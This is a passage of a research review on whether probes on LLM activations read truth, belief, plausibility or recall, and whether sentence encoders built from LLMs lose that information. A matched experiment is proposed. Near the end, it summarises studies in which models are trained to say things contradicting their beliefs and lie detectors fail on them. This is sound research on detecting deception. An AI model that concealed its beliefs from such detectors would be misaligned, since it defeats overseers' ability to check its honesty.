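Most of these differences disappear when an encoder is built from an LLM, as Qwen3-Embedding and the models converted with LLM2Vec are. Developers discard the layer that predicts the next token, choose a pooling rule and apply contrastive training. NV-Embed-v2 and Linq-Embed-Mistral, two of the better predictors in PEEK, both start from Mistral. An encoder and the LLM it starts from have the same pretraining text, width and number of layers, and almost the same number of parameters. They also have the same knowledge before contrastive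 training.

Converting an LLM into an encoder often takes little training. In *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2024), an extra round of contrastive training before the main one improved retrieval by 8.2 points for XLM-RoBERTa-large but made almost no difference for the LLM Mistral-7B. This suggests that the LLM's vectors were already close to what an encoder needs. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) leaves an LLM's weights unchanged and uses a second LLM to generate a few extra input vectors for it. Its average score on a standard embedding benchmark is within 2.6 points of the scores of encoders fine-tuned with LoRA.

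No published study appears to have trained truth probes on both an LLM and the encoder built from it. Ashuach and colleagues probed Qwen3-Embedding-8B but not Qwen3-8B, and used questions instead of statements. Namjoo and colleagues tested an encoder built on Gemma 2 but not Gemma 2 itself. Sharma and colleagues compared encoders built on Mistral and Qwen with Llama's activations.

### What contrastive training changes

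Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, followed texts through the layers of 31 models. In ordinary LLMs and in encoders built on LLMs, a text's nearest neighbors become more stable towards the later layers, while in BERT-type encoders their stability hardly changes with depth. By this measure, encoders built on LLMs still process text like LLMs, but their main directions of variation change about one and a half times as much from layer to layer. These are averages over families of different models, so contrastive training may not be the only cause of this difference.

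Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, compared eight encoders with their own backbones. They embedded 10,000 Wikipedia texts with both models and found the main directions $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ along which the backbone's vectors vary. Writing $h$ for a text's backbone vector and $\hat h$ for its encoder vector, they measured the average change along each direction:

$$v_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat h - h) \cdot u_j\big]$$

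The change along the first direction was by far the largest. It was a decrease for most of the contrastively trained encoders and a small increase for GritLM, which is trained on next-word prediction at the same time.

The measure $v_j$ does not establish that information in the other directions, perhaps including truth, survives, because it averages positive and negative changes. Suppose the backbone places true statements at $+1$ and false ones at $-1$ along some direction, and contrastive training moves both to 0. The true statements change by $-1$ and the false ones by $+1$, so with equal numbers of each, the average change is zero even though that information is completely lost.

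Nie and colleagues also passed the vectors through the backbone's output layer to see which words scored highest. For the backbone's vectors, these were often words like "and" and "the", while for the encoders' vectors they were words related to the text, such as "disease" and "birds" for a question about the diseases of parrots. This suggests that contrastive training makes the topic more prominent in the vectors, and true and false statements about the same city share a topic.

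Adeola's encoder provides more direct evidence that contrastive training can make some information harder to use. After extra training on altered facts, it did worse than before on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Wallat, Zhang and Anand (2023) found in *The Effect of Masking Strategies on Knowledge Retention by Language Models* that models forget facts learned in one training task when they train on another. Neither study tested whether an encoder built from an LLM loses information about truth.

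*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) offers a useful experimental design. It trains truth probes on Llama-2-7b-chat and applies them, unchanged, to a fine-tuned copy of the model. Accuracy rose from 69.2% on the original to 75.2% on the copy for logistic regression, and from 70.5% to 74.5% for a probe based on average vectors. The copy was not a sentence encoder, but the result shows that a direction for truth can remain similar enough after fine-tuning for a probe trained beforehand to still work.

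### A matched experiment

A direct test would compare a backbone with its own encoder on the same statements:

1. Choose the models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B are a good pair because both use one-way attention. A model converted with LLM2Vec would be a useful second case. BehnamGhader and colleagues change the attention before they start contrastive training, so researchers could probe the model after each stage and separate the two effects.

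2. Train a control copy of the backbone on the same texts with next-word prediction, for about as long as the contrastive training. If this copy also loses information about truth, the cause is further training in general.

3. Keep only facts that the backbone can recall. BEAR's method works for this, but a fact should count only if the model recalls it in several wordings. In one case, BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80% when the wording changed. Researchers could set aside the facts that the backbone fails to recall as a check, since a probe that scores well on those is probably using the wording.

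4. Write the true and false statements so that each name appears equally often in both. Add negated and reworded versions, and compute a text floor for every set.

5. Store the vectors from all layers of each model, using both the last token and the average over tokens. Include the encoder's official embedding, since that is what its users get.

6. Divide the topics into three groups, one for training the probes, one for choosing the layer and pooling rule, and one for the final test. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so two pooling rules give 72 combinations. If they were all equally good and independent, the best one would look about 2.4 standard errors better than it was.

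7. Train a logistic regression and a small network on each model's vectors. Also apply the backbone's probes to the encoder without retraining them.

Because the two models' probes label the same statements, a test set of modest size can reveal a small difference in accuracy. If the probes disagree on 20% of 2,000 independent statements, the standard error of that difference is about $\sqrt{0.2/2000}$, or one percentage point. The standard error would be larger if several statements were about the same city, because those statements would not be independent.

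### What each outcome would mean

| Result on new topics, for facts the backbone recalls | Meaning for the claim that similarity training discards truth |
|---|---|
| The encoder's official embedding does as well as the backbone's best layer | The claim is false for this encoder |
| The embedding does worse, but the encoder's middle layers do as well as the backbone's | The network keeps the information, but less of it is usable in the embedding |
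| All the encoder's layers do worse, and the control copy does not | The claim is largely right for this encoder |
| The encoder and the control copy both do worse | Further training causes the loss, whatever its objective |
| The backbone's probe fails on the encoder, but a newly trained one works | Training moved the information without removing it |
| The encoder does as well on plain statements but worse on negated ones | The encoder keeps associations between names but loses some of what is needed to judge a claim |
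| The backbone's own probe scores close to the text floor | The experiment cannot test the claim |

The second result would also require comparing the embedding with the backbone's last layer under the same pooling rule, because an LLM's last layer is often worse than its middle layers even without contrastive training. If the two scores are equal, similarity training has not removed anything at that point in the network.

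Encoders with frozen backbones would help show where information about truth is lost. PromptEmbedder never changes the LLM's weights, and *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) describes a version of contrastive training that adjusts only the pooling step. Neither method can erase facts from the backbone, so if their embeddings also failed to show whether a statement is true, the cause would have to be the added inputs or the pooling.

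Testing one pair of models would not answer the question for all encoders, because the information an encoder keeps depends on which texts it is trained to match. Training an encoder to match questions with correct answers, using wrong answers as hard negatives, rewards keeping information about truth more than training it to match headlines with articles does. GritLM would also be useful to test, since its training continues to reward next-word prediction. If it kept information about truth that purely contrastive encoders lost, researchers could preserve that information by combining contrastive training with next-word prediction.

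## Whether activation probes read truth

The claim that embeddings encode meaning while activations encode truth holds only if activation probes read truth. A probe learns to reproduce labels, and other properties of a statement can match those labels almost as well as truth does. The probe might read the LLM's belief, meaning what the LLM treats as true, rightly or wrongly. It might read plausibility, the probability the LLM assigns to the sentence as text. Or it might read recall, which is whether the LLM has retrieved a stored association between the things named, even if the statement gets their relation wrong.

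If the LLM has learned that Oranjestad is in Aruba, all four readings label "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" as true. The table shows how a probe for each property would label some harder statements. The two birthplace examples are from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

| Statement | Truth | Belief | Plausibility | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oranjestad is not a city in Cuba", when the LLM knows where it is | True | True | False | False |
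| "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", when the LLM knows it was Honolulu | False | False | True | True |
| The same sentence, when the LLM has the birthplace wrong | False | True | True | True |
| "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland", a wrong guess about someone the LLM knows nothing about | False | No view | True | False |

### Marks and Tegmark's evidence for truth

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested Llama-2 models on simple statements whose truth the models had very likely learned. Probes trained on number comparisons also worked on Spanish–English translations, which is evidence that the probes detect truth rather than recall. Judging that ninety-one is larger than fifty-two does not depend on a stored link between two names, so training on the comparisons would have done little to produce a probe for such links.

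"The Geometry of Truth" tested whether probes detect plausibility rather than truth, using 10,000 pieces of text that made no factual claim. Each ended in the token an LLM ranked either most likely or 100th most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on statements about word translations, where log-probability and truth have a correlation of 0.95. Adding "not" changes the correlation to −0.89, because an LLM still gives a high probability to the right translation after "does not mean", where it makes the statement false. The same probes scored below chance on some of the datasets where probable statements tend to be false. Probes trained on city statements with and without "not" were nearly perfect on negated translations, so plausibility cannot explain their success.

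Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations to see whether the LLM's answers followed. They gave the model two translations marked "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a third for it to mark. While it processed the third, they moved its activations along a probe's direction, far enough to turn the average false statement into the average true one by that probe's measure. Let $D$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". The effect on false statements is

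$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}$$

If $D$ is 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, and the shift raises $D$ for the false statements to 0.35, the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 means the shift makes the model accept false statements as confidently as true ones. They also ran the experiment in reverse, shifting true statements toward false.

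| Source and type of direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with and without "not", difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| The same, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons, difference of averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| The same, logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
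| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| The same, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

Directions learned from city statements strongly affect the model's answers, but so does one direction learned from likely and unlikely text. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability nearly coincide in the translations they used. Repeating the experiment on negated translations would separate truth from probability.

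A probe can classify statements well using a direction in the activations that the model hardly uses. Logistic regression trained on number comparisons classified translations well, but moving the 13B model's activations along the direction it found changed the model's answers very little. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) illustrate the difference with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses every tip will forecast well using only the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a pattern in the activations counts as a belief only if the LLM uses it.

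### More capable models do better

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes would appear to find a truth direction even in an untrained model. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 when Llama-3.1-8B had random weights, and 1.0 when it had its trained weights. The signal therefore comes from training, but models also learn associations and plausibility in training, so the probes could be detecting those rather than truth.

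Bao and colleagues then trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as a success. Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six topics. Probes on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, those on Llama-3.1-70B on five, and those on its instruction-tuned version on all six. The researchers conclude that capable models represent truth more consistently. But a probe that scores barely above 0.5 would be useless in practice.

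Probes trained on simple statements also worked on questions with answers. On MMLU's exam questions, they generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer TriviaQA questions 20 times each, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. A probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, of which 64.1% were correct. About four in five of the rejected answers were therefore wrong, but the probe still accepted nearly two-thirds of all wrong answers.

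### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann applied Azaria and Mitchell's method to LLaMA-30b, an earlier and larger model than Llama-2-7b. They trained probes on affirmative statements from other topics and tested them on negated ones. In a second version, they added affirmative statements from the test topic and 550 or so negated statements from another topic. These are the results for layer 56 of 60:

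| Accuracy (%) | Affirmative | Negated, first version | Negated, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Companies | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |

They conclude that the probes had learned something that matches truth only in the original kind of statement.

Bürger and colleagues replied in 2024 that LLMs do represent truth, but along two directions. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything else that affects the activations, one can write their account as

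$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average vector. The general direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ separates them in opposite ways. The product $\tau p$ is 1 for "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" and also for "Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba". It is −1 for both versions with Cuba. So $t_P$ behaves like a direction for whether the two names belong together, which Marks and Tegmark call "close association".

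A probe trained on affirmative statements by subtracting averages learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements, true and false differ along $t_G - t_P$. Whether the probe transfers depends on the sign of

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

The probe transfers if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and reverses the labels if $t_P$ is longer.

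Adding a few negated statements to the training data barely reduces the weight on $t_P$. If a share $\pi$ of the training statements are negated, with true and false balanced in each group, the probe's direction becomes $t_G + (1-2\pi)\,t_P$. Levinstein and Herrmann had about 16,000 affirmative statements, so the negated ones made up around 3% and $t_P$ would keep 93% of its weight. With equal numbers of both kinds, as in Marks and Tegmark's training data, the $t_P$ term is zero. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues proposed uses polarity labels as well as truth labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe it as finding one direction for truth and one for polarity, then combining a statement's positions along the two.

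In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the relative importance of the two directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $t_P$ explains about 38% of the variation related to truth at layer 7, and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues studied, each explains about a third. In the middle layers, $t_G$ explains more than $t_P$. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative city statements have an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, but transfer well by the middle layers.

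The layer may therefore explain some of what Bao and colleagues attribute to the model. They probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where the formula predicts a score near chance, and a probe at a middle layer might have succeeded on more than four topics. But the layer does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they used late layers. Their result could be due to their older model or to their probe, which was a network trained on statements with many different templates.

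In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, probes trained and tested on negated statements scored as well as they did on the originals. The paper takes this to mean that the earlier failure lay in the trained probe, not in the LLM. But if every statement in a set contains "not", a probe that detects close association can score well by reversing its answers, so the result does not show that the probe found truth. A better test would mix affirmative and negated statements and use a topic absent from the training data.

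### Plausible falsehoods

Random swaps produced statements such as the one about a flying zebra, which a probe could reject as implausible. Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false statements to which the LLM assigned a high probability, as measured by perplexity, which is lower for more probable text. They kept a fact only if its true version was among the most probable tenth of the candidates, as a sign that the LLM had learned it. They then drew a false version from candidates whose perplexity was less than 10% above that of the true one.

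With this change, many false statements were more probable than the true ones. Probes trained on the original statements still averaged 74.5% accuracy on Llama-2's layer 16, down from 83.2% on the same five topics in the original data. A probe for sentence probability should have scored near chance or below. On OPT's layer 20, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 64.8%. Accuracy on Llama-2 barely changed for cities (89.4%) but fell from 78.8% to 58.4% for animals, for which only 116 statements remained.

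The probes therefore detect more than the probability of the whole sentence, but they may still be detecting associations between specific names. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the LLMs gave some endings a low perplexity whatever the subject was, so a false statement could get a low perplexity just because it named a common country. A probe could reject that statement because the city and the country are not associated with each other.

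Scores were much lower on answers that the LLMs wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times and kept the questions that the LLM answered correctly about half the time. Probes trained on these answers averaged at most 59.4% for Llama-2 and 58.3% for OPT. Recognizing hard questions could have raised scores in Bao and colleagues' test, but not in this one, because each question contributed similar numbers of right and wrong answers. An LLM that answers a question correctly only half the time may also have no settled belief about the answer, so the low scores are weak evidence of how probes perform on facts that the LLM knows well.

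### Rewording, counting and arithmetic

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests whether probes can still separate true statements from false ones after changes that preserve meaning. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They retrained the probes on each altered set, so a drop in performance could not come from a probe that had learned the old format. On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.96 or higher. AUROC fell as typos, punctuation and word order made the text less familiar to the model, as measured by perplexity. Translation also lowered AUROC, although it did not raise perplexity.

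Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the cause, because on MMLU the decline was about as steep for questions the LLM answered correctly in their normal form. But the LLM might fail to recognize a misspelled name and so be unable to judge the statement, even if it normally represents truth. Machine translation can also introduce errors. The decline shows that the information is fragile, but both beliefs and stored associations can be fragile. It was steepest for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, so the advantage Bao and colleagues found for capable models does not extend to every kind of robustness.

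Poulis and colleagues varied how much work it takes to check a statement. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" takes only two facts and a comparison. With five cities, the LLM has to keep count. A probe trained on the two-city version scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version, while one trained on five cities reached 0.82. Truth was partly readable from the activations for the longer lists, but along a different direction. Probes had similar trouble with sums of two or three operations.

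The arithmetic results also include some of the best evidence that probes read truth. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of city statement, including negated ones. The average rose to 1.0 when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. Training on sums could not have taught the probe to detect whether a city and a country belong together.

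However, asking the question also changed the learned direction. For simple city statements, the directions learned with and without the question were almost at right angles. An LLM may assess a statement differently when its next token depends on that assessment. Azaria and Mitchell probed statements without asking the question.

### Recall of a wrong association

Cheang and colleagues make the most direct case for recall. They had LLMs complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and sorted the results into correct answers and two kinds of error. To tell the errors apart, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied heavily on the subject. The other errors were "unassociated", mostly guesses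 about obscure subjects. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They trained and tested separate detectors for each kind of error, with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

| AUROC against correct answers | Llama-3, associated | Llama-3, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last-token activations | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
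| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probe detects guesses well, but so does a count of page views, which contains no information about the answer. Much of the probe's apparent truth detection could come from detecting subjects the model has little information about. The probe is far worse at detecting errors about familiar subjects.

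The remaining 0.69 is hard to interpret because Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors that all rely on the subject more than the average correct answer does. If half of the correct answers fell below that average and the other half looked just like the errors, a probe that treated stronger reliance as a sign of error would reach an AUROC of 0.75 without detecting truth. The selection also partly explains why the errors resemble correct answers, though Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

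The probe was also at a disadvantage because it used the last layer, which often gives worse results than a middle one. It used activations from the end of the prompt, before the LLM had written its answer, whereas Azaria and Mitchell's probes used activations from finished statements.

Associated errors can show whether a probe reads truth rather than recall, but they can't distinguish recall from belief. If Llama-3 has wrongly learned that Obama was born in Chicago, a probe that perfectly read its beliefs would accept that answer, just as a probe that read recall would. To distinguish the two, researchers would need errors that the LLM makes in one wording and corrects in others.

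### Belief and truth

Labeled data usually doesn't separate truth from what people generally accept. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that researchers can only label statements whose truth they can settle, so a probe might learn "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks" and score just as well as one that learned truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their own data has this limitation.

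Methods that need no labels have the same difficulty. Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022 looking for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann note that the probabilities that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and that it is not also add up to 1. When they tried the method on LLaMA-30b, it was 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect "not".

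Other tests change what the model treats as true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) places affirmed or negated premises before a statement to check whether a probe's outputs are coherent enough to count as the model's judgments. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, a premise can change the probe's output for the statement that follows. A probe for belief should respond to a relevant premise, but a false premise should not affect a probe for truth about the world.

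Role-play raises a similar problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three LLMs playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially when the right and wrong answers came from the same character.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold beliefs that contradicted what they said, and checked for those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only told to lie. A judge that read the reasoning reached 82% balanced accuracy, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

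### What this does to the comparison with embeddings

Azaria and Mitchell created false statements by random swaps, and few of their statements were negated, so a probe could score well by checking whether two names belong together. Llama-2-7B gave the best results in their 2023 study, with an average accuracy of 83.0%, but Bao and colleagues' probes on the same model failed on negation in all six topics. Those probes used layer 12, and a later layer might have done better. Still, the 83.0% average is not good evidence that the model represents truth as distinct from association.

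If its probes mainly detect associations, the 29-point gap over BERT may reflect how many facts the models have learned rather than a difference in kind between them. BEAR recall scores already predict most of that gap. Sentence encoders can store associations too, so one that had learned as many facts, in a form a probe could use, might score about as well.

The argument that LLM activations differ in kind from sentence embeddings relies on later results from other models. Probes trained on sums also worked on statements about cities, and probes trained on number comparisons worked on translations, with correct answers on negated statements. Recalled associations do not explain these results. But Marks and Tegmark, Bao and colleagues, and Poulis and colleagues all probed only generative LLMs. Their results are evidence that some LLMs represent something close to truth, but they would be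 evidence that embeddings lack it only if an encoder with comparable knowledge failed the same tests.
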